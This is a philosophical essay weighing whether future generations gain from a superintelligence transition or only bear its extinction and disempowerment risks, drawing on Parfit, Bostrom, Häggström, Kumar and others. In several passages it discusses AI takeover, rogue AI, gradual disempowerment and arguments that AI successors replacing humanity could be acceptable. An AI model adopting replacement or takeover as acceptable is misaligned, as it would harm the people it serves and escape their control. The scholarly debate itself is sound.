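# Do future people gain from advanced AI, or only bear its risks?

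## The question, the people concerned and the alternatives

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Many researchers, and some of the people who run those companies, think the attempt could end in an existential catastrophe, which is either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Everyone who will decide whether to run that risk is alive now, but most of the people who would live with the result are future people, meaning everyone not yet born when the decision is made, whether they are born next year or in a million years. They cannot vote on the decision or be consulted about it, and if it leads to human extinction, they will never exist.

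People disagree about whether future people would benefit from the AI transition, the period in which AI passes from human-level ability to superintelligence and reshapes society. Some hold that future people bear the danger and gain nothing they could not have had more safely. Others hold that future people stand to gain more than anyone now living. The dispute is also about how fast humanity should go through the transition, if at all.

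### Two views of what posterity gets

The view that future people only bear AI's risks has roots older than modern AI. In *Technology and Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas (1972) argued that modern technology changes ethics by creating duties towards the future that older moral systems never had to cover. One of his rules, which appears in the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, forbids making the existence of humanity as a whole "a stake in the hazards of action", however large the possible gain.

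The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, applies the idea to AI using the example of a taxi ride. You are in the back seat with your two closest relatives, a bridge ahead has begun to lift, and the driver offers to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. You say no. Häggström sees three differences between this driver and the head of an AI company. Nobody knows the probability in the AI case, the stakes are vastly greater, and the driver at least asked. He thinks all three oblige the company head to show more restraint than the driver. The last difference is worse for future people, because a company could not get their permission even if it wanted to.

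Extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all later generations from being born. Häggström cites a conservative estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that 10<sup>16</sup> people could yet live on Earth. On that figure, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of ten billion lives, more than the present population. Häggström doesn't rely on this calculation. Multiplying tiny probabilities by enormous numbers makes him uneasy, and he thinks the threat to people now alive is reason enough for action.

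To show that future people *only* bear the risks of advanced AI, the argument also needs a claim about the gains, which is roughly that faster development mainly helps people alive today. Someone who has cancer in 2026 may die if the cure doesn't arrive until 2046, but someone born in 2200 loses nothing from that delay. Any extra danger from faster development, however, falls on future people as well as the living.

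Defenders of building superintelligence start from the dangers humanity faces without it. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that if humanity forgoes it, 170,000 people will go on dying every day and some existential risk will remain, which he expects to grow as other powerful technologies arrive. He therefore prefers to compare the choice to risky surgery rather than to Russian roulette. A superintelligence that did what people wanted could help states avoid war and counter new bioweapons. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, a leading AI company, but writes for himself, makes a similar point in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* A civilisation, like a person, has a background rate of death, in its case from things like nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and safe superintelligence could plausibly lower that rate a lot. If the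 rate became very low and stayed there, humanity would have existential security.

Future people have far more at stake in a small yearly risk of extinction than living people do. Over one lifetime, the risk is low enough that most people ignore it, but a line of descendants lasting many thousands of years would have to survive it every year.

Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, believes AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, speed up economic growth and create a world of abundance (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). Not building it, he says, would either deprive humanity of these things or leave AI in the hands of authoritarian powers. If he is right about the cures, people alive today will get them partway through their lives, and many will die before they arrive. Everyone born after they arrive will have them from birth. On this view, future people would receive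 most of the benefits, so it is odd to describe them as only bearing the risks.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom's paper, contains the best-developed calculation in favour of moving quickly, but it gives this second view less support than one might expect because it counts only the interests of people who already exist. In a preface to the forum version, Bostrom says that he had planned to add an impersonal analysis, which would also count people who may or may not come to exist, but set it aside for future work that "might never get done". Häggström, who cares about future generations, objects to this omission in *Full speed ahead!*. His objection seems right, but it shows only that a defender of haste must argue separately that future people would gain, not that they would lose.

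### Why "benefit" needs a baseline

Both views rely on the word "benefit", which has no definite meaning without a baseline, the alternative we compare an outcome to.

Whether future people benefit from fast AI development depends on the alternative it is compared with. Suppose fast development produces a cure for Alzheimer's disease in 2035, and a woman born in 2040 grows old without the disease. She is better off than she would be with the medicine of 2026, and perhaps enormously better off than in a world that never finds a cure. But she is no better off than on a slower path that finds the cure in 2055, because she would be fifteen when it arrived and would not need it for decades.

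Bostrom's arithmetic shows how much the answer depends on the alternative. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and about 1,400 with it, because medicine would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy twenty-year-old. Let *x* be the chance that launching superintelligence kills everybody. If the only alternative is never to launch, launching now raises life expectancy whenever (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. Bostrom then adds the option of launching later, after more safety work. With that option, if the starting risk is high, it is often better in the model to wait, typically for a few years. For example, launching now at 90% risk gives a higher life expectancy than never launching, but a much lower one than launching five years later at 50% risk.

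No choice would keep the present world going indefinitely, though people often use that as their baseline, and Bostrom is right that no risk-free baseline is available. But it doesn't follow that someone asking how fast to build advanced AI should compare it with never building it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the picture of AI as a gamble with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the size of the risk depends on what builders and governments do, so the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. A critic of haste can accept all of this. If care changes the odds, a careless transition has to be better than a more careful one, as well as better than no transition.

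### Three options

Most of what people propose falls under one of three options, and each can serve as the baseline for the others.

Under *fast development*, companies and states advance AI about as quickly as they can, and superintelligence comes as early as the technology permits. Under *slower development*, humanity reaches superintelligence later and spends at least part of the extra time making it safe. Under *no superintelligence*, humanity never builds it.

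Proposals for slower development cover a wide range. Carlsmith favours "capability restraint", his term for holding AI development back where safety requires it. In his preferred version, developers would have to meet a safety standard at each new level of ability, and would have a real prospect of approval once they did. He guesses that a world with ideal coordination would take at least several extra years. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would wait far longer. They want a treaty of unlimited duration, though Bostrom reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually. If he is right, they too favour slower development, at the far end of the range.

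Calls to "stop" are ambiguous in the same way. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He says slowing to 50 isn't enough: "You need to stop the car!" This could mean stopping until the fog lifts, which amounts to slower development, or stopping permanently, which means no superintelligence.

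People could also forgo superintelligence and still build other kinds of AI. Carlsmith discusses Anthony Aguirre's proposal to give up systems that combine generality, autonomy and high capability, and to build "tool AI" instead. Aguirre hopes that tools can deliver much of what people want from the more dangerous systems, but Carlsmith suspects that the sacrifice would be larger than Aguirre hopes. How much tools can deliver matters a good deal to future people, because they wouldn't need superintelligence for any cure that tools could find.

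All three options describe what humanity as a whole does. A single company that stops developing advanced AI doesn't move the world from one option to another if its competitors continue.

### Three outcomes

A path that reaches superintelligence can end, broadly, in extinction, in lasting disempowerment or in success.

In lasting disempowerment, unlike extinction, people survive and go on having children but permanently lose control of their future, either to AI systems or to a small group that commands them. This could begin without a coup. One contributor to Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*, who also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, thinks that humanity could lose its power and then die out, either quickly through a rogue AI or gradually, and that such an ending may be more likely than not. Control by a small group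 also worries people in the industry. In *Our principles*, Sam Altman (2026), the head of OpenAI, hopes for widespread flourishing but calls it "not guaranteed" and names power in the hands of a few as the alternative. Either kind of disempowerment becomes lasting through lock-in, an arrangement of power or values that later generations cannot undo.

Success means that superintelligence exists, people still direct their own affairs, and the promised gains are real. The word refers to the eventual outcome, which may come gradually, because Carlsmith expects that the first years after safe superintelligence might still hold other serious dangers.

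Extinction and lasting disempowerment are both existential catastrophes, but they affect future people differently. Extinction would prevent them from existing, while disempowerment would leave them living under a bad order they had no part in choosing. The claim that posterity bears the risk is easy to understand for disempowerment, because the victims would exist. It is harder to understand for extinction, because explaining who has lost what, when there are no future people, requires some philosophical argument.

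(The division is coarse. It has no place for AI that stalls short of superintelligence, or for a tyranny that collapses after sixty years.)

### An invented example

Some figures will help to keep the comparisons honest. They are invented, and nobody should read them as a forecast.

| | Fast development | Development 20 years slower |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the transition causes extinction | 20% | 10% |
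| Chance that it leads to lasting bad rule | 5% | 2% |
| Background extinction hazard while waiting | none, as there is no wait | 0.1% a year |

In the example, "lasting bad rule" means lasting disempowerment. The background hazard is the probability each year that a catastrophe unconnected with the AI transition ends humanity, given that humanity has survived until then. Carlsmith uses the same rate, 0.1% a year, for existential catastrophes from causes other than AI, which comes to roughly 10% over a century.

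The percentages for extinction and bad rule belong to the whole transition and not to any one product. Häggström shows why one has to say so. If developers thought a 2% chance of extinction acceptable for each new model, and kept releasing models, then after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. (With independent risks it takes thirty-five.)

### Where AI stands in December 2026

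Nobody has yet built superintelligence, but the subject is no longer remote. Amodei (2026) reports in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI now writes most of the code at the major AI companies, and that progress has become drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to help build the next generation of AI. In November an AI-written proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Leading laboratories now openly discuss how fast to proceed. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but insisted that companies must keep building smarter AI. Hours earlier, Amodei had disclosed that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore (2026)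 in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Amodei still considers a halt infeasible and undesirable.

### The order of the judgement

To judge between the two views, we first need to know who is affected. This is hard because the pace of AI will change which people are born, and a choice that does this cannot make those people worse off than they would otherwise have been (the non-identity problem). We then need to know what future people would gain if the transition went well, and which of them would receive it, since a world can grow very rich while most of its people see little of the wealth. After that, we can compare the value of those gains with what people would have without superintelligence, or if it arrived more slowly. Only then can we judge whether future people could accept the risk, because that depends on what they would gain, how likely they are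 to get it, and what they could have had instead.

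## Deciding who can gain or lose when the choice affects who is born

The woman born in 2040 who grows old without Alzheimer's disease on the fast path almost certainly doesn't exist on the slower one, although comparing her life on the two paths assumes that she does. On the slower path, her parents have different jobs and keep different hours, if they meet at all. They conceive on another night, or a few seconds later on the same night, and a different sperm reaches the egg, so even if they have a daughter, she is a different person.

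So anyone who says that future people would gain or lose by a decision about AI has to say which future people.

### Children born soon, distant people and possible people

A child already in the womb when governments and companies decide how fast to build AI will be born whichever pace they choose, so their choice can make her better or worse off. She could get a cure at thirty instead of fifty, or die with her parents in a catastrophe when she is nine.

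Few people would have been born whatever choices earlier generations had made. The philosopher Gregory Kavka called this the "precariousness" of existence, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that even a split-second delay would very probably change which sperm fertilises the egg. Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher who did most to make the subject famous, asked how many of us could truly claim that we would have been born in a world without railways and motor cars. In the Intergenerational Justice Review's *The scope of the non-identity problem* (2019), Jörg Tremmel argues that by the standards of law or statistics a single policy often has no significant influence on who is born, while Jonas Harney thinks that virtually every small act can change the identities of distant people. This disagreement hardly matters for AI, because a technology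 that transforms work and medicine will disturb the timing of conceptions at least as much as the railway did, and the people of 2200 will owe their existence to the path humanity took.

Then there are the people who would have lived if humanity had gone on, and who never exist if it ends.

Who belongs to each of these groups depends on when the danger comes. At roughly today's rate of 130 million births a year, 2.6 billion people would be born during a twenty-year wait, and nearly all of them would be alive when the transition came. In the invented example, slower development halves the chance that AI causes extinction. But extinction at the end of the wait would kill those people, whereas extinction now would prevent them from being born. Whether that makes the later catastrophe worse depends on whether someone who is never born loses anything.

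### Parfit's Risky Policy

Parfit illustrated the difficulty with a story about nuclear waste, which Kumar (2018) quotes in full in *Risking Future Generations*. A community must choose between two energy policies, both completely safe for at least three centuries. It chooses the riskier one, which gives people a somewhat higher standard of living for the next hundred years and buries radioactive waste where no earthquake will happen for the next few centuries. Many centuries later, an earthquake releases the radiation, and thousands of people born after the leak get an incurable disease that has no effects until it kills them at about forty. Their lives are short but worth living.

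Most people feel sure that the community acted wrongly. But none of the victims would have lived to eighty under the safe policy, because different people would have met and had different children, and the victims would never have existed. This is a problem for person-affecting views, on which an outcome is better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone. The risky policy was worse for nobody, so on such a view the community seems to have done nothing wrong.

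A few philosophers accept the conclusion that the choice is not wrong. David Boonin thinks we sense wrongdoing here out of habit, because low wellbeing usually means that somebody made somebody worse off, and we forget that nobody did in this case. The reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that people who have read Parfit keep the distinction clearly in mind and still think the choice is wrong. That seems to me an accurate report of how people react, but it doesn't explain what makes the choice wrong.

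The same reasoning rules out the usual complaint about AI. If fast development leads to a tyranny in 2150 whose subjects have bearable lives, none of them can say they would have been freer had humanity developed AI more slowly, because they would never have been born.

If the non-identity problem defeats the claim that hasty AI development harms future people, it also defeats the claim that it benefits them. Charlotte Unruh, in the same issue of the Intergenerational Justice Review, shows this by reversing Parfit's example. Her community declines to accept a slightly lower standard of living for a few centuries in order to give people in the further future certain benefits. The "Unlucky People" who live without those benefits would never have existed had the community chosen otherwise, so its choice did not make them worse off. By the same logic, the other policy would not have made the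 "Lucky People" better off. The woman without Alzheimer's disease is one of the Lucky People.

Ramon Das, also writing in the Review, offers a way to keep using the word "benefit". He suggests that "Esther has benefited from industrialisation" can mean that she is better off than if she had grown up from birth in a poor, undeveloped country. This compares two upbringings in the same world, so it would help in asking whether AI's gains reach everybody, but it can't show whether that world should have built AI faster.

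We can compare whoever occupies a given position, even if different people occupy it on each path. "The people of 2200 would be healthier on path A than on path B" can be true even if no individual exists on both paths, just as "the president is taller than he was in 1900" can be true of two different men. Philosophers call this being better or worse off *de dicto*. Parfit worried that no familiar moral principle lets us conclude from such a statement that anyone has been wronged. That worry matters if we want to accuse someone of harming the people of 2200, but much less if we only want to know on which path people in 2200 would live better, which seems to be what most participants in the AI dispute mean.

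### Whether existing can benefit anyone

A defender of fast development might say that the woman gains after all, because the fast path gave her a life. (The slower path would have given somebody else a life, so this is no argument for haste.)

John Broome argues that nobody can gain by coming into existence. If it were better for a person to live than never to have lived, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been nobody for it to be worse for. Bykvist (2007), in *The benefits of coming into existence*, allows that by creating a person we can create things that are good for her, but denies that she is better off than she would have been, since nothing has any value for someone who doesn't exist, "not even neutral value".

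Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, think that Broome's argument fails at its second step. "Better for" is a relation between a life, the absence of that life, and a person. The relation can hold because the woman exists, but it would not hold if she had never existed, since there would be no person to complete it. So her life can be better for her than non-existence without it being true that non-existence *would have been* worse for her. Their test is what a guardian angel who cares only about her would prefer. The angel would prefer a good life for her to no life, and no life to a life of torment, without needing to assign any level of wellbeing to a person who isn't there. Greaves and Cusbert (2021), in *Comparing existence and non-existence*, also reject the metaphysical argument against such comparisons, because they say it would imply that no world is better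 than any other for any person.

Nebel (2019) points out in *Asymmetries in the Value of Existence* that neither side has an entirely comfortable position. But denying that existence can be better or worse for someone creates a problem for anyone who also holds a person-affecting view. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz ask us to compare a future in which everybody has an excellent life with one in which the same number of different people live in hell, where the choice doesn't affect anyone now alive. If existence can't be better or worse for anyone, the first future is better for nobody, and a person-affecting view can't rank it above the second. If the first future were instead a successful AI transition and the second the worst kind of permanent tyranny, the view would still give us no basis for hoping for one over the other.

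Even if Arrhenius and Rabinowicz are right, though, the benefit has no matching loss. Survival is better for the people who then exist. Extinction would not be worse for the people who then don't. (Melinda Roberts disagrees about the metaphysics. She gives a person who never exists a wellbeing of zero, which would let us say that missing a good life leaves her worse off. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that wellbeing presupposes being.)

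### Everyone born later has survived the gamble

Suppose the AI transition can end only in extinction or success. If it ends in extinction, no more people are born, so everyone born after the transition lives in a world where it succeeded. Only the people alive at the time of the extinction bear the loss, including children born between the decision to proceed and the catastrophe.

People will be born after the transition to advanced AI only if humanity survives it, so the critics' claim that posterity bears the risk is false of all of them. But this doesn't help defenders, because it would be just as true if the chance of extinction were 99%. In Häggström's example, a taxi driver wants to jump the gap in a bridge. If the car lands safely and the passengers later have children, those children will all have parents who survived. Their being glad of it is no evidence about whether the driver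 should have jumped.

The picture changes if people can survive into a bad outcome. Out of 100 fast transitions in the example, 20 leave nobody to be born and 80 leave survivors, who live under bad rule in 5 cases. Slower development leaves survivors in 90 cases out of 100, with bad rule in 2. Given that AI does not cause extinction, the chance of bad rule is then

- fast development: 5/80 = 6.25%
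- slower development: 2/90 ≈ 2.2%

The background hazard during the wait has about a 2% chance of ending humanity before the transition. This shrinks the 2 and the 90 in the same proportion, so the second figure doesn't change.

Bad rule is nearly three times as likely after a fast transition as after a slower one. The people born under it would be real victims, and the argument from survival doesn't change that. However, the percentages measure how likely each outcome is, which can differ from the share of people who would experience it. If a tyranny kept the population small, fewer than one in sixteen later people would live under it on the fast path.

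Choosing a path by this number alone would be a mistake, because it leaves out the cases that end in extinction. A transition with a 70% chance of extinction and a 1% chance of bad rule would give survivors a 1/30 chance of bad rule, or about 3.3%, which looks safer than 6.25%.

The non-identity problem also applies to the victims of bad rule. If their lives are worth living, they can't say that the gamble made them worse off, since without it they would not exist. If their lives are worse than no life at all, most philosophers would agree that the gamble harmed them, though David Heyd denies even this. Elizabeth Harman avoids the comparison by counting an act as harmful if it causes pain, disease or another bad state, whatever would have happened otherwise. On her account, a tyrant's subjects are victims even if they are glad to be alive. Unruh's point suggests that a critic who uses harm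 in this sense should let the defender call a cure a benefit in the same sense, without asking who would have existed on the slower path.

### Wronging people without making them worse off

The simplest solution is to drop the person-affecting view. On an impersonal view, an outcome can be better even if nobody in it is better off than they would have been. The best-known version, the total view, ranks outcomes by the combined wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. On the total view, Parfit's community acted wrongly because the people who live after the earthquake have worse lives than other people would have had in their place. Extinction is also an enormous loss on this view because it removes all later good lives from the total.

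A well-known objection to the total view is that it ranks a vast population whose lives are barely worth living above a smaller one whose lives are very good, if the vast population has more total wellbeing. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion. He later suggested measuring both how much an outcome benefits people together and how much it benefits each person, but didn't settle how to weigh the two against each other.

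Kumar objects to the impersonal answer on different grounds. We usually give what we owe to particular people priority over other reasons. If we owe duties of this kind to each other, but owe future generations only a concern for the general good, the interests of the living will tend to prevail whenever the two conflict. Such a conflict is easy to imagine with AI, since some patients alive today will die if a cure comes late.

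He therefore wants to show that a reckless choice wrongs future people themselves. He starts from T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which holds that an act wrongs someone if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Objections to a principle come from standpoints, such as "someone who will live in the further future", rather than from particular individuals, and they depend on what anybody in that position would typically have reason to want.

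Kumar supports this with an account of risk. Doctors tell a couple to take a drug for six months before conceiving, to avoid a risk of severe birth defects. The couple ignore the advice and have a healthy child. Kumar thinks they still put that child at risk, because risk depends on what they could know when they chose, and they couldn't know which child they would have. In the same way, we can put "the people of 2200" at risk without knowing who they will be. Someone who speeds past a parent and child on a quiet street wrongs them even if he hits nobody, and on Kumar's view a reckless policy wrongs later people even if the disaster never happens.

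If Kumar is right, people born after a reckless AI transition could have a complaint about it even if everything went well. Parfit replied to arguments of this sort that a person who is glad to exist would waive any right that her creation violated. Kumar answers that her lack of regret doesn't make the choice permissible, because the people who made it still showed too little respect for whoever would come later.

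Kumar's argument gives critics of haste only limited support, for two reasons. First, Kumar leaves an interest in existing out of the standpoint, and he accepts that if nobody ends up living in the further future, the choice was wrong but wronged nobody there. His account therefore applies much better to bad rule than to extinction. Second, Parfit's community took its risk for a small gain to itself and its near descendants, whereas the people of 2200 might want what AI offers, such as medicine or protection from engineered pandemics, as well as wanting not to live under a tyrant. Kumar's argument establishes that they are owed a justification, but not that none could be given.

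Rendall (2011), in *Non-identity, Sufficiency and Exploitation*, bases our obligations to future people on fairness. In his example, a country builds nuclear weapons and enjoys eight generations of peace, until a war kills two-thirds of the population and leaves all later generations struggling in a polluted world. He is concerned mainly about people born after the war, into a damaged world, and less about those alive when it comes, who also stood to gain from deterrence but were unlucky. He argues that we owe future people enough for a decent life and then their fair share, and that we can cheat them of it even if each of them is glad to have been born.

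Rendall imagines ten flats and a thousand applicants. If tenants may sign away their right to a habitable home, landlords will let the flats to whoever accepts the worst conditions. Each successful tenant is pleased, since otherwise someone else would have got the flat, but tenants as a class do worse than they should. He thinks we should forbid such waivers, and that we likewise should not let future people "waive" their rights in return for being born.

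The comparison is imperfect because the rejected applicants are real people who need somewhere to live, and possible people are not. Rendall anticipates this with the case of ticket scalpers, whose overcharging seems unfair to the buyers even if we set aside the fans who missed out. This answers the objection fairly well for people born into bad rule, but it is harder to see how it helps with extinction, which leaves no later people to receive too little. It also leaves open who would get the larger share of the gains from a successful transition. Rendall's complaint would be strong if the living kept most of the gains and left later generations most of the danger, but much weaker if the gains went mainly to later generations.

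### What is bad about extinction

Whether extinction matters beyond the people it kills is a separate disagreement, and philosophers take three main positions on it.

Some think that extinction is bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it would cause. They would see nothing bad in humanity dying out peacefully because everyone freely decided not to have children. On this view, the 20% chance of extinction in the example endangers only people alive at the time. Bostrom's decision to count only existing people then leaves out less than Häggström's objection suggests, although it still leaves out children born before the catastrophe and anyone born under bad rule.

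Others think that having no future is a further loss. Parfit argued that the difference between a war that kills 99% of people and one that kills everybody is much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Finneron-Burns recounts in *'Humanity'* that he also described people who care chiefly about science, the arts and moral progress, whose highest achievements would come in future centuries, so the loss need not be a sum of happiness. A critic of rushing AI who thinks extinction would be terrible beyond the harm to people now alive needs some view of this kind, and can hold it without claiming that unborn people suffer the loss.

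The third view is that a world without people would be better than one with them, because it would contain no human suffering or because other species would recover. Nearly everyone who holds it, including the philosopher David Benatar, condemns killing people to bring that world about. An AI system that killed everybody would therefore be a catastrophe on all three views, though they differ on how to judge the absence of people afterwards.

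### Whether AI successors would be posterity

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, points out that an asteroid strike could leave the Earth lifeless, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would presumably carry on, build their own civilisation and perhaps spread through space. He calls this a catastrophe of replacement. He says it would be an absolute disaster for the eight billion people alive, but not the astronomical loss Bostrom had in mind when he estimated that the future could hold far more than 10<sup>23</sup> lives.

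If only people who already exist can gain or lose from the choice, we should weigh the danger to them against the benefits to them. Barnett would accept a year's delay to cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not ten years' delay to cut it by one, because he estimates that faster medical progress might save nearly a billion people who would otherwise die in that decade. He favours acceleration because he thinks the risk is very low and delay would barely reduce it. His case for speed rests mainly on people alive today, who are also the people critics say gain from haste.

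The argument depends on what the successors would be like. Dylan Richardson, commenting on the essay, doubts that they would have minds much like ours or build a civilisation; they might have only brief bursts of experience, some of them horrible. Toby Tremlett notes that people could use AI to make a bioweapon that killed everyone before machines could look after themselves, in which case the power stations would fail and the AI would end too. Barnett expects that sophisticated AI systems would be conscious, and sees no reason to think that only biological brains can have moral value. He may be right about brains in general, but the argument also requires that the particular systems that displaced us have lives worth having.

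I think the most damaging objection comes from another commenter, Denkenberger. Even if AI successors had good lives, a future under their control would be very unlikely to have exactly the same value as one under human control, and with so much at stake, even a tiny proportional difference would be astronomical. Barnett answers that preventing a takeover now might only postpone the loss of human control, in which case we should count a few extra centuries or millennia of human rule rather than billions of years. Denkenberger replies that this works only if the eventual loss is certain. If humanity has even a small chance of keeping control for good, the stakes remain enormous. Barnett's point about postponement does show that a critic must give some reason to expect a lasting difference and can't rely on large numbers alone.

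Finneron-Burns rejects replacement for another reason. She would define humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing, so replacement would end it however well the machines do. She draws on Bernard Williams's idea that something can matter to us, as members of our species, without mattering from the point of view of the universe. By contrast, Bostrom defines humanity as Earth-originating intelligent life, and Toby Ord, in *The Precipice*, would include any new moral agents that we gave rise to. On definitions like these, humanity could continue without any human beings. Derek Shiller goes further and argues that if artificial beings would live much better lives, we should engineer our own extinction to make room for them.

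Her definition captures what many people want to preserve, but it can't settle whether an AI system's happiness counts. If that happiness does count, someone with a purely impersonal view, who doesn't mind which humans live in 2200 so long as they live well, needs a further reason to mind whether the people or systems living then are human. But if AI successors replaced humanity, the claim that human descendants will enjoy AI's abundance and medicine would be false, because those descendants wouldn't exist and the gains would go to the successors.

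### Who counts as a beneficiary or a bearer

In the table, "later people" are humans who are born after the transition and whose existence depends on the path taken. Children born before a catastrophe can gain from AI or die from it like anyone else.

| View | Are later people beneficiaries of success? | Are later people bearers of the risk? |
|---|---|---|
| Person-affecting, and existence cannot benefit | No: none of them is better off than she would have been | No, in extinction or under bad rule |
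| Person-affecting, and existence can benefit | Yes, if their lives are worth living, but equally so on any path that creates them | Only if bad rule makes their lives worse than no life |
| Comparison of whoever lives at a given date | Yes, if people at that date live better than on the other path | Yes under bad rule; extinction leaves nobody to compare |
| Impersonal total view | Their wellbeing counts in full, whoever they are | Bad rule lowers the total; extinction is a vast loss that no later person suffers |
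| Contractualist wronging by risk | Their interest in good lives counts, but not an interest in existing | An unjustified risk wrongs them even if all goes well; extinction leaves none to wrong |
| Enough and a fair share | Yes, if they receive both | Yes under bad rule; the case is unclear for extinction |
| Extinction is bad only for those it kills | The view does not settle this | Not in extinction; the view is silent on bad rule |
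| AI successors count as posterity | Humans can be if they survive; after replacement only the successors can | The people alive at the takeover bear the loss, and the successors may gain |

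## Listing what success would give later generations

The main gains that defenders of superintelligence promise from a successful transition are material abundance, much better medicine and existential security. All three would benefit people alive in 2200. But people today are far richer and healthier than people were in 1850, and they owe almost none of that to AI, so a critic can fairly ask how much of the promised improvement people in 2200 would get even without advanced AI.

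### Bringing a gain forward or making it possible

The Alzheimer's cure that arrives in 2035 instead of 2055 helps people who would have developed the disease in those twenty years. If it develops at about 75, they were born between 1960 and 1980, so none of them is a future person. But if the cure were for a cancer that develops at age five, and AI brought it forward by the same twenty years, the children it saved would be born between 2030 and 2050, so all of them would be future people.

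More generally, if people need a cure at age *a*, and AI moves its discovery from year *T* to an earlier year *t*, the gain goes to people born between *t* − *a* and *T* − *a*. Anyone born later has the cure either way. Different individuals are born on each path, so this compares the people born in a given year on one path with those born that year on the other. If nobody would ever find the cure without superintelligence, every later generation gains.

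AI might also move a whole field ahead and keep it there. If medicine stayed fifty years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, doctors in 2200 would have the medicine of 2250, and their patients would be better off. Each generation would benefit from this lead until the time when everything there is to find would have been discovered without AI anyway.

### Material abundance

Amodei expects that AI far better than people at most cognitive tasks will speed up science, technology, the running of businesses and its own improvement. The boldest version of this claim is in his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), where he predicts that powerful AI could fit a century of scientific and social progress into five to ten years, with faster growth in poor countries. But he thinks sharing the benefits fairly would take deliberate effort.

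One way AI could benefit later generations is by becoming what economists call an "invention of a method of invention". A better way of making discoveries keeps raising output, unlike a one-time improvement such as a better engine. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI in Science*, a study from Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, that such a technology would bring a lasting increase in productivity growth. As a baseline, they note that output per person in the United States has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years.

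With growth of 2% a year, Americans in 2200 would be about 31 times as rich as they are now, even without superintelligence. If AI raised growth to 10% a year (an invented figure), they would be that rich by about 2062, nearly 140 years sooner, and people born in the years between would gain enormously. People born in 2250 would gain only if they were still richer than they would have been with 2% growth.

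Later generations would gain more from AI if growth would otherwise run out. Codreanu and colleagues mention research suggesting that new ideas are getting harder to find, and warn that ageing populations and government debt threaten the 2% trend. If incomes without superintelligence would level off at three times today's, superintelligence would make further growth possible, and every later generation would be richer for it. So anyone who says that posterity *needs* superintelligence for abundance has to argue that growth would stall without it, not just that AI would make growth faster.

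Fast growth also needs more than ideas. Barnett, who favours accelerating AI, notes that spending more on medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI machines in hospitals, because the machines depended on advances in other industries, such as large-scale helium liquefaction, that medical research alone would not have produced. Abundance in 2040 would likewise need mines, factories and power stations that take years to build. Many people already fear that data centres will raise their energy bills, and Amodei thinks AI companies should cover the increase. He also warns that an economy could get stuck with very fast growth and very high inequality, which would make average income a poor measure of how most people live.

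### How much AI has sped up science

All three gains depend heavily on faster research, and by late 2026 there is a fair amount of evidence about whether AI speeds it up. The evidence is strongest in mathematics, where AI has already solved a number of open problems and a computer can check every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, a 2026 paper on AI scientists, argues that formal subjects may speed up first because automatic checking has made validation easy. Biologists have no such check, because somebody has to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system, as Hall explains in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*.

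Codreanu and colleagues examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini and more than 2,600 specialised scientific models, and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. But about 44% said that their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection, and 41% had a longer backlog of untested hypotheses. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. The survey recruited from online panels, which may have overrepresented keen users, and saving time does not by itself show that scientists are making more discoveries.

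Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), summarised in Korean in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), analysed 207,000 research sessions and modelled how far AI could raise scientific output. With AI's present abilities, output in statistics and computer science roughly doubles. If AI did every step that isn't physical, output would rise by a factor of up to 15 or 16. Anthropic's researchers present these as scenarios that depend on their assumptions, not as forecasts.

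Laboratory work holds back biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026), another summary of the study. If experiments take up half the time in a research project, and AI does everything else instantly, the project still takes half as long as before. The largest speed-ups are therefore in subjects that don't cure disease on their own.

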